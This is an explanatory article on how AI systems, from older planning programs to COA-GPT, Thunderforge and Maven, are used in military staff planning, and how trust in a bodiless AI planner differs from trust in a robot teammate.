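# AI as a partner in military strategic and operational planning, and how it differs from a robot teammate

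## What does a military planning staff do, and where does AI come in?

Military planning turns an aim set by a government or a senior commander into orders that units can carry out. A commander usually does this with a staff of officers, each with a speciality such as intelligence, operations, artillery or supply. The staff studies the problem, drafts candidate plans, tests them and writes the orders, while the commander makes the decisions. Much of the staff's work is reading and writing under time pressure, so it is an obvious place to try AI systems that handle text. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the US Army and private companies have spent several years trying generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) in planning events and command exercises.

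### Strategy, operations and tactics

Armed forces sort their decisions into levels, commonly called strategic, operational and tactical. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) has four levels because it splits the strategic level into national and theatre levels.

Suppose a government wants to reinforce a threatened ally across an ocean. At the strategic level, political leaders decide whether the ally is worth the risk of war and which diplomatic and economic measures should accompany the troops. A theatre command, the headquarters responsible for all the country's forces in that region, fits the reinforcement into its wider strategy there. At the operational level, the same command and the headquarters directly under it design the campaign. They decide which forces sail first, from which ports and under what escort, and what has to happen before the slow ships carrying tanks can leave.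 At the tactical level, a destroyer captain hunts a submarine, and a brigade unloads, drives inland and digs in.

The levels overlap, and a theatre commander works at more than one of them. But the levels still matter. The U.S. Army warns that tactical operations become a series of disconnected actions without the context that the higher levels provide.

Hochfellner (2026) argues in *Operational Art In The Digital Age* that a tactical unit concentrates on a particular task, whereas an operational headquarters has to balance several efforts, and success in one can use up what another needs. Assigning extra escorts to the first convoy might bring it through safely but leave the second with none. Waiting for more escorts protects the ships but gives the enemy three weeks. The command must also work with other services, foreign navies, civilian ministries and aid organisations, and has little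 information about how any of them will behave.

### The seven steps

The US Army plans using the military decision-making process, which its *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) defines as an iterative way to understand the situation and mission, develop a course of action (one candidate plan) and produce a plan or order. The process has seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis, course of action comparison, course of action approval, and orders production. The same seven steps appear in an older Army manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*, so the process is much older than the software now being introduced into it.

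A theatre command directs several services at once, so it uses the joint planning process, which also has seven steps. The first is "planning initiation", the last is "plan or order development", and the five in between have almost the same names as the Army's. The two processes differ more in scale than in sequence, because joint planners work over longer periods and with more civilian involvement. The U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026) is a primer for people who plan at theatre level. Because the steps are so similar, the reinforcement of the ally can illustrate the Army's version.

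At *receipt of mission* the staff gathers orders, maps and intelligence, and updates its running estimates, in which each section tracks the facts and assumptions in its field. The Army's guide teaches planners to write down a fact (the brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel), then why it matters (that is enough for only 24 more hours of manoeuvre), then what to do (ask for 400,000 gallons more, and set a line beyond which the brigade will not advance if the fuel does not arrive). The commander decides whether to run the full process or a shortened one and how to divide the time, as a rule leaving at least two-thirds of it to subordinate units for their own planning. A chief of staff can issue this first guidance if the commander cannot.

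In *mission analysis*, the staff works out what the problem is. It searches the higher headquarters' order for specified tasks, which are written in the order, and implied tasks, which are unwritten but necessary to carry it out. "Land a division at the eastern port by day 30" would be a specified task, and clearing mines from the approach would be an implied one. The staff also lists constraints and risks, studies the enemy, terrain, weather and population, and separates facts from assumptions. An assumption has to be likely to be true and necessary for planning to continue. In the guide's example, which also suits the sea crossing, a commander assumes that a battalion from the United States will be available in 30 days. That depends on loading time, usable ports, good weather and whether the enemy interferes.

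The staff uses all this to draft a mission statement for approval. The commander then issues the commander's intent, a short statement of purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when the plan fails. The commander also chooses the pieces of information, typically ten or fewer, that later decisions will depend on.

In *course of action development* the staff compares the strength of the two sides, generates options, assigns forces to them and describes each in a sketch and a written statement. The theatre staff might propose one large convoy to the main port, or several small ones to lesser ports. The commander decides how many options are worth the time (in a real emergency, just one) and which go forward.

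*Course of action analysis* is mostly a wargame, a simulated contest in which the staff plays each option move by move against an enemy who reacts. It produces a matrix showing which unit does what and when, and a list of decisions the commander will have to make and when. *Comparison* then scores the surviving options, often by multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results. For example, suppose the single convoy earns 3 for speed and 1 for safety, and the dispersed convoys earn 2 and 3. With equal weights, the dispersed plan wins by 5 to 4, but if the weight on speed is tripled, the single convoy wins by 10 to 9. The staff can propose criteria and weights, but the commander has the final say on them because they reflect what the commander is willing to lose.

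During *approval*, the commander picks an option, alters it, merges two or rejects them all, and accepts the risk of that choice. During *orders production*, the staff writes the order and its annexes, and the commander approves and signs it.

*Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook from the Army's lessons-learned centre, reports that units often skip steps in the planning process when they are short of time, both in training and in real operations.

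### Where the software enters

A large language model is an AI system trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. It answers, reasons and drafts by producing text piece by piece, so it can summarise an order or put a rough idea into army format. The training rewards plausible text, which is usually but not always true.

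A decision support system is any software that gives a person information or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. Such systems are much older than language models, and include programs that calculate how fast a port can unload ships. An AI planner is software that analyses a military problem or proposes plans and, unlike a robot, has no body. Some AI planners are built around a language model, and others use search or simulation.

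Three captains on the staff of a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, described for the Modern War Institute how the staff used such tools during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. They do not name the products. When the brigade received its mission, one tool extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order. Another produced a structured draft of the mission analysis. Once the officers had a concept, the lead plans officer talked through it for twenty minutes in front of a map, and thirty minutes later software had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade order. The staff also used the tools to keep timelines and matrices consistent after each change and to generate awkward questions, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through half an hour early.

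The officers built the courses of action by hand. They also kept AI out of setting the commander's intent, accepting risk, authorising fires and signing the order.

Other military schools have also started with mission analysis. A team at the US Marine Corps' Command and Staff College wrote in War on the Rocks that language models were most clearly useful for divergent thinking, which means widening the range of ideas before narrowing it, and that this is easiest to see during mission analysis. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how the Army's equivalent college tested AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps, on the same stage.

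Mission analysis needs much clerical labour, as the captains say, but it also needs more conceptual judgement than they suggest. The U.S. Army calls the intelligence work done at this step the fundamental assumption on which the rest of the plan is based, and if the staff misses an implied task here, every option that follows will omit it. The brigade's section chiefs checked the output and found wrong unit names, invented control measures (the lines and points on a map that coordinate units), and travel times off by thirty to sixty minutes, all in polished prose.

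The captains value AI because it frees time for thinking. Denzel (2026) disputes the premise in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, arguing that headquarters now most lack the willingness to say no.

### Advisers, weapons and teammates

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target itself, so its mistakes take effect at once. An AI planner's mistake takes effect only if it gets past the staff member who reads the draft, the commander who approves it and the subordinates who carry it out. Any of them may notice, for example, that a port in the plan has no working crane.

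US policy on autonomous weapons requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a 2022 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, extends this concern to AI advice, because an AI recommendation may also lead to the use of force. The chapter cites a NATO working group's conditions for meaningful control: people need freedom of choice, a way to influence the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. A planning staff usually has freedom of choice, but predicting where a language model will go wrong is much harder.

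Such software counts as a teammate only if it and the people it works with depend on each other's work, and if it has some autonomy in carrying out its part. The National Academies use a definition of a team from research on human teams: two or more individuals with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. A soldier relies on a rifle, a helmet and a map, but none of them is a team member. Several people also don't form a team if each reports separately to a superior and gets separate orders.

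Human-AI teaming means people and AI systems working interdependently on a shared task. In human-robot teaming, the machine has a body and acts in the same physical setting as the people or on their behalf. An uncrewed boat that hunts mines ahead of the convoy is a robot teammate, while software that helps the staff rework the sailing schedule as ships break down is an AI planner. The planner's lack of a body changes how people can check it.

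The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate". He argues that it misleads users about what the machine can do, and that a term like "supertool" makes it clearer that people stay in control. The committee kept the word but conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of it. It replied that members of a team need not have equal authority or responsibility, and that armed forces have long worked with animals. By the committee's own test, the Fort Polk transcript software seems to be a tool rather than a teammate. Software that raises questions about a plan, takes in the staff's answers and revises its part would come closer to being a teammate.

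### Trust and its failures

Suppose an AI planning system estimates that unloading a division will take four days. *Trust* is the human planner's belief that the system will help, which in this case means believing the estimate is sound. *Reliance* is acting on the system's output, in this case by writing four days into the schedule. A tired planner with no time to check the estimate may rely on it despite having doubts.

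*Calibrated trust* matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. A planner might rightly accept the system's estimates of unloading times but doubt its guesses about enemy submarines.

*Automation bias* occurs when people stop checking a machine's output and so follow its wrong advice or miss what it leaves out. For example, a planner copies the machine's figure of four days even though a port report on the same desk mentions a broken crane.

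*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite error, rejecting a correct figure because a machine produced it.

*Anchoring* means staying close to the first proposal seen, even after its faults appear. For example, the staff learns about the crane but still spends the night patching the plan for that port instead of looking at another. Anchoring also happens without software, but software that delivers a complete first draft in minutes gives a staff something to anchor on very early.

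### Most of the evidence is tactical

Much of the published research on AI and military decisions concerns tactical planning, or experiments in which people identify targets with a machine's help. In the Fort Polk exercise, one brigade had about a day to plan and worked on a connected, unclassified network. Claims about strategy often rely on results like these, though there are good reasons not to.

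AI's help is harder to score in planning than in identifying objects in images. A vehicle in a photograph either is a tank or isn't, so researchers can count correct answers with and without AI. There is no known correct answer for how to reinforce an ally. The operation happens once, if at all, and a sound plan can fail through bad luck.

Planning horizons, methods and products also vary greatly between levels, as the U.S. Army stresses. A brigade receives its purpose, boundaries and deadline in a written order, so software can extract its tasks from the text. A theatre command has to settle many of these things itself, in talks with politicians and allies who may disagree about what they want.

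Brigade-level findings could overstate or understate how useful AI would be to a theatre staff. Theatre staffs handle more text and often have longer to check it, which might make AI more useful to them than to a brigade. Findings about people, such as a tendency to stick to the first draft, probably apply across levels better than findings about the quality of a machine's plans, because officers take their habits with them when they move to higher staffs. That presumption still needs to be tested with theatre planners.

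Some of the published work on AI for theatre-level planning describes systems that people intend to build. War Room (2024), the Army War College's online journal, announced work on an AI "strategic advisor". Planners could discuss questions with it, such as whether stationing troops near an adversary's border would risk escalation.

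## How does an AI system produce a plan, and which headquarters use one?

In the 1990s and early 2000s, the US Army funded several computer programs that each took over one part of the planning process. Tests of two of them with officers are still useful because newer systems also have to simplify a battle before they can reason about it, and someone still has to judge whether the resulting plan is good.

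### Planning programs before language models

Fox-GA (Hayes and Schlabach, 1998) helped brigade staffs find courses of action by imitating evolution. The program stored each plan as a string of 36 ones and zeros, which recorded ten choices, such as which units advance along which route and when to commit the reserve. It began with random plans and tested each one in a simple wargame. It then kept the best plans, made new ones by joining the first part of one string to the last part of another, occasionally flipped a digit at random, and tested again. The best plans appeared after 200 to 300 rounds.

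Most of the programming effort went into the wargame. It reduced the battlefield to a few routes and the lines where a defender would stand, and it calculated losses from the ratio of forces wherever the two sides met. These simplifications made it crude but fast enough to test 3,000 plans a minute, while a staff working by hand needed 10 to 15 minutes to play one plan against one enemy plan.

Fox-GA tested each plan against six different enemy plans and averaged the results to get its score. This favours plans that hold up whatever the enemy does, but a plan with a good average can still fail badly against one enemy plan. A plan that scores 9 against five enemy plans and 1 against the sixth averages 7.7, so it beats a plan that scores 7 every time. A commander who fears the sixth case would want the plan that always scores 7. Fox-GA at least left that choice to the staff. It showed them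 10 to 20 plans with different troop formations, and they picked three to five to develop.

Hayes and Schlabach used one scenario and had not yet run a detailed trial with users. In their comparison, Fox-GA did far better than random search, and for any given formation it found better plans than a method that improves one plan step by step. But the same wargame guided the search and scored the results, so the comparison is evidence that Fox-GA searches efficiently, not that its plans would work in a real battle. A more recent program, described in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), also generates and scores plans in parallel.

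The Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, or CADET, handled the stage of planning after Fox-GA's. The commander supplied the concept as a sketch and a short statement, and the program turned it into a detailed timetable. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how CADET used stored knowledge of military tasks to break each large task into smaller ones. It assigned units to them, chose routes, and estimated time, losses and fuel. It also estimated how the enemy would react and added a response. CADET worked on all of these together because each affects the others. For example, a battalion that takes a longer route to avoid detection arrives later, burns more fuel and may find the enemy already there. A finished plan could contain 500 actions and took about 20 seconds to produce on a laptop.

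To compare CADET with human staffs, Kott and colleagues took five brigade attacks from past exercises, for which they had the staffs' handwritten timetables. CADET produced its own timetable for each attack, and a retired officer corrected 2 to 3 per cent of the entries. The researchers also made a disguised copy of every plan, tidying the human ones to look machine-made and adding spelling mistakes to CADET's. Nine senior officers, some recently retired, each graded four plans without knowing who or what had produced them. On a scale of 1 to 10, where 5 meant typical current practice, CADET averaged 4.2 and the staffs 4.4.

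A staff needed about 16 person-hours per plan, and CADET with its editor needed about 0.4. People who had seen similar exercises estimated the first figure, and the second leaves out the time spent entering the commander's sketch. Even so, the evidence that CADET saved time is stronger than the evidence that its plans were equally good. The grades had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so with only 36 gradings a real one-point difference could easily go undetected.

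The officers who used CADET had trouble reading its timetables, even though they knew the format well. Kott and colleagues suggest that such a table works as shorthand for one's own thinking but is much less useful for following someone else's. Some judges also disliked the amount of detail, apparently because they assumed a staff had wasted hours on it.

In a second experiment, at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, one team of eight officers planned by hand and another planned with CADET and other aids. The aided team finished much faster and produced work of comparable quality. But only one team used each method, so the results could reflect differences between the officers as well as the effect of the software.

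Weasel, a program from around 2005, generated possible enemy plans. An analyst entered assumptions, such as how far forward the enemy had come and whether it would defend every approach, and the program listed every arrangement of enemy units that fitted them. Its displays copied the sketches that analysts draw on map overlays. The analyst could switch off an assumption and immediately see the new possibilities. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder describe a test with 18 people from the US Army and Air Force, each of whom worked through three scenarios. Two evaluators scored the results. Weasel clearly improved the work of the 13 people with intermediate experience. It made no significant difference to the five experts, but that group is too small to rule out a benefit.

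In one scenario, Weasel's list left out every plan in which the enemy covered all approaches. Average quality did not fall, but some people repeated the omission. Hayes and colleagues say in one sentence that three people did so and in others that five did, compared with one person who made the same mistake working by hand. Of the five, three were experts, and four had drafted their own answer before seeing Weasel's. An earlier study of airline flight planning had suggested that drafting first protects people from a machine's mistakes. It did not seem to do so here, but five people are too few to be sure.

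### COA-GPT step by step

Fox-GA and Weasel could only combine choices that their programmers had listed in advance, and CADET needed its task knowledge written out by hand. A language model can work from a mission described in ordinary sentences. The US Army Research Laboratory used this ability in COA-GPT, an experimental system that writes courses of action and revises them on request. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built it on two OpenAI models from late 2023, GPT-4 Turbo for text alone and GPT-4 with vision for text and images. Both models are several generations old, so the results are out of date.

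The test mission sent an armoured task force across a river by several bridges to destroy the defenders and seize an objective on the far side. The model received the mission and the terrain as text, including the names and coordinates of the four bridges. A data file listed all 16 friendly and 17 enemy units with their types and exact positions. In some runs the researchers added a satellite picture with the units drawn on it.

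Goecks and Waytowich put military doctrine into the prompt, the text that a language model processes before it answers, instead of training a model on military manuals. The doctrine was only a few sentences long and named six forms of manoeuvre (including envelopment and frontal attack), four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. It did not explain when an envelopment is better than a frontal attack, so whatever the model had learned about that came from its general training.

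The model returned each plan in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that other software can process. One field contained the plan's name, and another contained a description of the strategy and an argument that the plan was feasible, acceptable in its risks, suitable for the mission and different from the alternatives. The last gave every friendly unit one of two commands, either to move to a point and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. The fixed format lets a game engine carry out the plan directly and makes it easy to check that every unit has an order. It also limits what a plan can contain, because neither command can be used to make the tanks wait until the artillery has finished. Much of a human staff's work goes into that kind of timing.

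The system draws the plan as arrows on a map, and the commander gives feedback by typing changes in plain language. For the experiment, the researchers fixed two comments in advance and used them for every plan. The first sent both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second assigned the scout to one bridge and split the remaining ground force into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit. Because the second comment supplies a large part of a plan, any improvement after it is stronger evidence that the model could follow a person's good idea than that it could come up with one.

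*Simulation.* Once a person approved the plan, the system ran it in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat across a bridge and each friendly unit destroyed. If 12 units cross, destroy 14 enemy units and lose 5 of their own, the score is 120 + 140 − 50 = 210.

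Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with a human expert and with programs that had learned the same mission by reinforcement learning, which is repeated trial and error guided by a score. The strongest of these programs had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. COA-GPT produced a plan in seconds, and the version that used only text scored higher on average than all the trained programs, even without human comments. The version that also used an image did about as well as the trained programs before it received human comments and better afterwards. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 per cent below the human expert's average.

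COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the expert or the trained programs, while destroying about as many enemies as the programs. Since its total score was still higher than theirs, the extra points must have come mainly from getting units across the bridges. Goecks and Waytowich suspect that COA-GPT lost more units because it gave each one a single order at the start, while every rival could give new orders throughout the battle.

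The evidence for this comparison is limited. The researchers generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. Because StarCraft II contains little randomness, runs of the same plan produce similar results, so the 50 runs per version amount to little more than five independent ones. All of them used the same map, against an enemy that mostly stayed in fixed positions.

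As of July 2026, COA-GPT was still a research platform. The laboratory took it to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large US Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), leaders at several levels of command can now draw on a shared map to direct the AI, and researchers can swap components without rebuilding the system. The programme's manager, Amar Marathe, said that conveying intent clearly to machines across a scattered team of soldiers and systems was a major scientific hurdle. The Army published no scores from the exercise and did not name the language model.

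### Does COA-GPT repeat the body count?

Vincenzo Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, has written the most detailed criticism of the system from a soldier's point of view. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, compares the system's scoring with the American body count in Vietnam, when the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and even accurate figures would have revealed little about the enemy's will to keep fighting. Gallitelli argues that the plan that kills the most enemies can still be worse than one that bypasses them, and that it can win the battle while damaging the purpose of the war.

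The comparison fits COA-GPT only in part. Its score also rewarded ground gained, and the bridges seem to have given it the lead over the trained programs. But Gallitelli is right that the score weighted friendly and enemy losses equally. Trading one friendly unit for one enemy unit did not change the score, whichever units they were and however much the commander would need them the next day. The score also left out civilians, morale and what happens after the objective is taken.

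Gallitelli also objects that COA-GPT plans as if its information were complete and every order had its intended effect. In war, commanders act on poor information and simple things go wrong, problems that Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, called fog and friction. The objection is accurate for the experiment, where the data file gave the true position of every enemy unit and no message got lost. Fox-GA, about 25 years older, did test each plan against six possible enemy actions.

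But these are faults of the test scenario more than of the method. A staff could give a language model a list of doubtful sightings and ask for a plan that still works if half of them are wrong. The experiment didn't test how well the model would do this. Goecks and Waytowich proposed a more realistic enemy as future work.

Gallitelli also warns of overfitting, in which a system learns its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones. He expects plans that are perfect in the simulation but do not carry over to the real world. The danger is greater for the programs that COA-GPT beat, because they had practised on that one battlefield for thousands of games, while COA-GPT had not practised there at all. Gallitelli writes at one point that the language model had prior training in military doctrine, but elsewhere he correctly says that the doctrine was in the prompt. The scores did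 not train the model either. They came after a person had approved the plan, so in this design a misleading score would do harm by misleading the commander.

Gallitelli wants to keep such systems and improve them. His proposed successor would revise orders during the battle, which would address a weakness the experiment exposed. It would also attach probabilities and ranges of risk to each plan, but this fits less well with his own argument. Much of his article covers earlier mathematical models of war that failed because nobody could measure morale or leadership, and a probability of success would depend on the same unmeasured things. It would still improve on a single score if it led the staff to ask where the number came from.

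### Why a course of action is only one of 13 steps

The US Air force's Transformational Model divides battle management, the direction of forces during a fight, into 13 steps, one of which is producing courses of action. Before that step, someone has to establish what is out there, which parts of it matter and which friendly forces are free to act. Afterwards, someone has to choose a plan, turn it into orders and notice when events have made it out of date.

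Two of these jobs, matching assets to effects and generating courses of action, are easy to confuse, but Vidra and Kanhai (2026) distinguish them in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*. Suppose a submarine threatens the convoy carrying reinforcements to the ally. Matching identifies a frigate, a patrol aircraft or another submarine as assets that could deal with it. Generation puts such assets in order, with branches for what may go wrong. For example, the aircraft searches first, the frigate closes in if the aircraft finds something, and the convoy turns south if it does not. If the match is wrong because the frigate is in port for repairs, the plan built on that match will fail, however well its branches are designed.

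This also explains why a good score for generated plans can mislead. Vidra and Kanhai, of the New York company Anote AI, built a small benchmark that plays invented plans against each other. They found that their software had stored each scenario's description without using it, so changing the scenario had not changed the plans. They fixed the fault. A benchmark that scores plans only on their structure could easily miss such a mistake, because a plan can be orderly and complete but have nothing to do with the situation.

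The older programs divided the work in a similar way. Weasel generated possible enemy actions, Fox-GA searched for a concept to counter them, and CADET filled in the details. A person carried the results from each stage to the next and could stop if a result made no sense.

### Dividing the work among several models

Newer designs join these stages in one system. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a chain of specialised models. One processes images and video, another handles speech and text, and a third tracks measurements that change over time. The system combines their results into a continuously updated map of the enemy.

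Reports never cover the whole enemy force, so the next model fills in the gaps. It starts from the enemy's doctrine, which may, for example, place command posts on high ground along the main line of attack and artillery behind hills. It fits that pattern to the real terrain, then adjusts it to the units that scouts and sensors have found. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines.

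A language model extracts the mission and the specified tasks from the higher headquarters' order and infers the implied tasks. Other models generate courses of action. A wargame tests each one against the most likely enemy plan and compares them by probability of success, expected damage and reliability. The commander then sees a recommendation and the reasons for it.

Park and colleagues want the greatest precision at mission analysis, but errors build up along the whole chain. If four stages are each right 90% of the time, and no stage corrects another, the chain is right only about two-thirds of the time. Units drawn with dashed lines are a particular risk, because a person reading the map can see that their positions are guesses, but that information is lost if the wargame counts them like any other unit. Playing only the most likely enemy plan also gives up the protection that Fox-GA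 got from using six.

The proposed system would simulate individual vehicles and weapons for a battalion or company. At the operational level, it would show whole formations on a grid and give each a single number for combat power. The proposal leaves out strategy because strategy also involves diplomacy and politics. The paper describes a design and reports no test results.

Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, instead divides the work among agents that run in parallel, each acting as a digital staff officer with its own speciality. An IEEE Spectrum report, excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, describes agents that criticise a war plan from the perspective of different domains, such as air or sea, and flag weaknesses that human planners may have missed. For the convoy, one agent might assess the submarine threat while another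 checks whether the ports can unload the ships in time. The system then combines the analyses for the planners. The design also calls for agents to query internal databases and run military simulations, so they need not rely on a language model's memory for a ship's speed or range.

The California company Scale AI leads the work, Microsoft supplies language models, and the weapons maker Anduril supplies modelling. Scale AI's head of public sector, Dan Tadross, says the operator will move from being "in the loop", managing one process closely, to being "on the loop", judging the options that the agents produce. This saves labour, but it also means that officers no longer see the intermediate results between stages.

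Agents that critique a plan in parallel can catch an error that a chain of agents would pass along, unless they all make it. Agents built on one language model could share its weaknesses, and their agreement would then be poor evidence that a plan is sound. Scale AI says its agents draw on a range of models, which should help. Bryce Goodman, who leads the project at the Defense Innovation Unit, concedes that a language model may present a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. A simulator with a map would catch that error, but not a wrong guess about what an ally will permit.

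### What headquarters use in 2026

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, is the most widely used AI system in Western headquarters. It combines satellite images, radar, flight paths, ship trackers and intelligence reports in one display, and uses computer vision to find and classify possible targets. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began nearly a decade ago. Staffs can also build their own applications on it, including planning tools. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems, according to the military's AI chief.

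Because one platform serves both target selection and planning, evidence about the first often turns up in arguments about the second. Selecting a target means deciding what to strike, whereas planning means deciding what the whole force should do, in what order, with what supplies and to what end. Gallitelli supports his case for AI in planning with the claim that units using Maven matched the targeting performance of the 2003 Iraq war with 20 soldiers instead of 2,000. That claim concerns finding and processing targets, so it is not evidence that any campaign plan improved. The same applies to reports, which Park and colleagues cite, that Anthropic's language model Claude has helped to analyse intelligence and rank targets inside Maven.

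The clearest public account of wartime use for work other than targeting comes from US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world. When the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, the command placed data scientists beside the officers on its operations floor. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, interviewed its chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson. Officers brought the data scientists a problem, and the data scientists aimed to deliver a first working version of an application within 24 hours. They built about 33 applications on Maven in the first two weeks, and the command still uses some of them.

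One tool searched diplomatic cables for news that could affect transport, such as a country closing its airspace to military flights. Another summarized a day's aircraft and cargo movements for the commander, including how many were late, in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people hours. These figures come from the official responsible for the tools, who gave no error rate. The tools do a different job from COA-GPT. They keep the staff's picture of the situation current, as a running estimate does, and leave people to decide what to move next. For a command that would have to carry a division across an ocean, early notice of a closed airspace may be more useful than another course of action.

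NATO's version of Maven became operational in a first, limited form during 2026. In November, Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reported that everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, had access to it, with a wider rollout to follow. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the rollout, said that the generals were convinced but that the resistance came from other colonels, who would rather stay with PowerPoint. At the time, he was leading NATO's first AI wargaming experiment of its kind, at Oxford Brookes University in England.

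Below theatre level, the US Army is replacing separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with one called Next Generation Command and Control. It lets soldiers and units up to the size of a corps run AI applications on shared data. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) announced in July that the system was ready to spread across the force. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reported that two divisions had tested it for nearly a year, but that officials said some parts might go no further.

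Thunderforge is meant for theatre commands. The Defense Innovation Unit announced it in March 2025, and US Indo-Pacific Command tried some of its functions in a tabletop exercise that June. The first rollout was to serve planners at Indo-Pacific Command and US European Command. The project was still at an early stage when IEEE Spectrum described it.

Outside NATO, there is more public evidence that AI planning systems are being developed than that they are being used. The chain of models described above comes from South Korea, where Park works at the defence ministry and Kim at the state's defence research agency. In Russia, according to a Saratoga Foundation report that Gallitelli cites, the 27th Central Research Institute is developing an automated command system. It would analyse intelligence, generate battle plans, pick the best one for the situation, and improve by teaching itself. Park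 and colleagues write that several countries are developing such systems, and that secrecy makes it hard to tell how mature they are.

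## What changes when the machine partner has no body?

A robot boat that hunts mines ahead of a reinforcement convoy and an AI planner that schedules the convoy's sailing can both be wrong, and people have to decide when to overrule them. But much of the research on how people work with military machines is about robots, drones, autopilots and missile defences, and some of its findings depend on the machine being a physical object people can watch.

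| | Mine-hunting boat | AI planner |
|---|---|---|
| What people can observe | Its position, speed and track, but not how its software interprets a sonar echo | The finished schedule, plus any reasons and sources the software displays |
| How soon an error shows | Often within minutes, if the boat stops or leaves its lane; a missed mine may show only when a ship hits it | At once for a wrong ship's name; weeks later, or never, for a bad judgement about a port |
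| How far one error spreads | Usually one lane, unless all the boats run the same faulty software | Every order, fuel request and escort timetable that reuses the figure |
| Who relies on it | An operator nearby or at a control station | Staff officers, then a commander who hears the result in a briefing, then the units that receive the order |
| Signals between partners | Movement, distance, lights and sounds, as well as messages | Words, numbers and map symbols one way; questions and edits the other |
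| Skills people need | Spatial judgement and the ability to follow several moving things | Knowledge of ships, ports and the enemy, and an eye for what a draft leaves out |

### Watching a robot and checking a plan

A sailor who sees a robot boat circle the same patch of water twice can suspect a fault without understanding its software. When an AI planner wrongly assumes that a crane works, there is no such visible sign, because the schedule looks the same whether or not the crane works. To find the mistake, someone has to ask where the unloading time came from and compare it with a port report.

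The advantage of watching a robot is limited, though, because the boat's most important output is a judgement, such as whether an echo comes from a rock or a mine, and a sailor on deck can't see that judgement being made.

An error can also become visible too late to correct. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how a US Patriot missile battery in Iraq shot down an American F/A-18 on 2 April 2003. The system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired a few seconds later and killed the pilot. An AI planner's error usually stays hidden for longer, but the staff also has more time to find it. If the ships sail in three weeks, for example, the staff has until then to find out about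 the broken crane.

Meanwhile the error spreads to other plans. The supply section orders fuel on the assumption that unloading will take four days, the escort commander plans the warships' return around that figure, and the division ashore expects its tanks on the fifth day. When the staff hears about the crane, it has to correct all these plans, including any that give the figure without its source. A robot boat that misses a strip of seabed endangers only the ships in that lane, and another boat can search the lane again. Robots lose this advantage if they share software, because a failure to recognise one type of mine would affect every boat.

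### From the operator to the commander

The boat's operator deals with the machine directly, but the commander who approves the sailing schedule may never see the AI planner. A staff officer checks the planner's draft, a section chief turns it into a slide, and a colonel presents the slide.

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) point out that the trust of commanders and other people behind a robot team also matters. They suggest mapping trust as a network, in which A probably trusts C if A trusts B and B trusts C. In *There's no “I” in HAT* (human-agent teaming), Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues recommend using this "transitive trust" deliberately, by having someone the organisation already trusts represent the machine.

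In a headquarters, this tends to happen whether or not anyone intends it. The commander trusts the schedule because the commander trusts the colonel, which is reasonable if the colonel has checked the work. But the commander's confidence may come from years of watching the colonel plan by hand, which is weak evidence of how well the colonel checks software. Doubts can also get left out as the plan moves up the chain of command. The officer who ran the AI planner may know that it had no recent data on the port, while the commander sees only a slide that gives the unloading time as four days.

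The boat's operator also reports to superiors, but mostly on past events, such as which lanes the boat has searched. A schedule is a prediction, so the commander has less to check it against.

### Signals that need a body

Webb and Hunt note that a robot can communicate with its human partners without words, such as through its movement and distance from them. They describe an experiment that Webb and others reported in 2024. Each of 22 people worked with two robot rovers in a test area of about 200 square metres, while ultrasound equipment tracked their movements. The rovers patrolled the edge of the area until the person called one over to help with a simulated search. At one point the researchers cut communications. Participants filled in questionnaires about trust before and after the mission.

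The change in a person's trust correlated with how closely they moved in step with the rover they used more. In interviews, people said that a robot that stayed close became "part of the team". But a robot that stood nearby without responding during the interruption frustrated them. One participant said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead."

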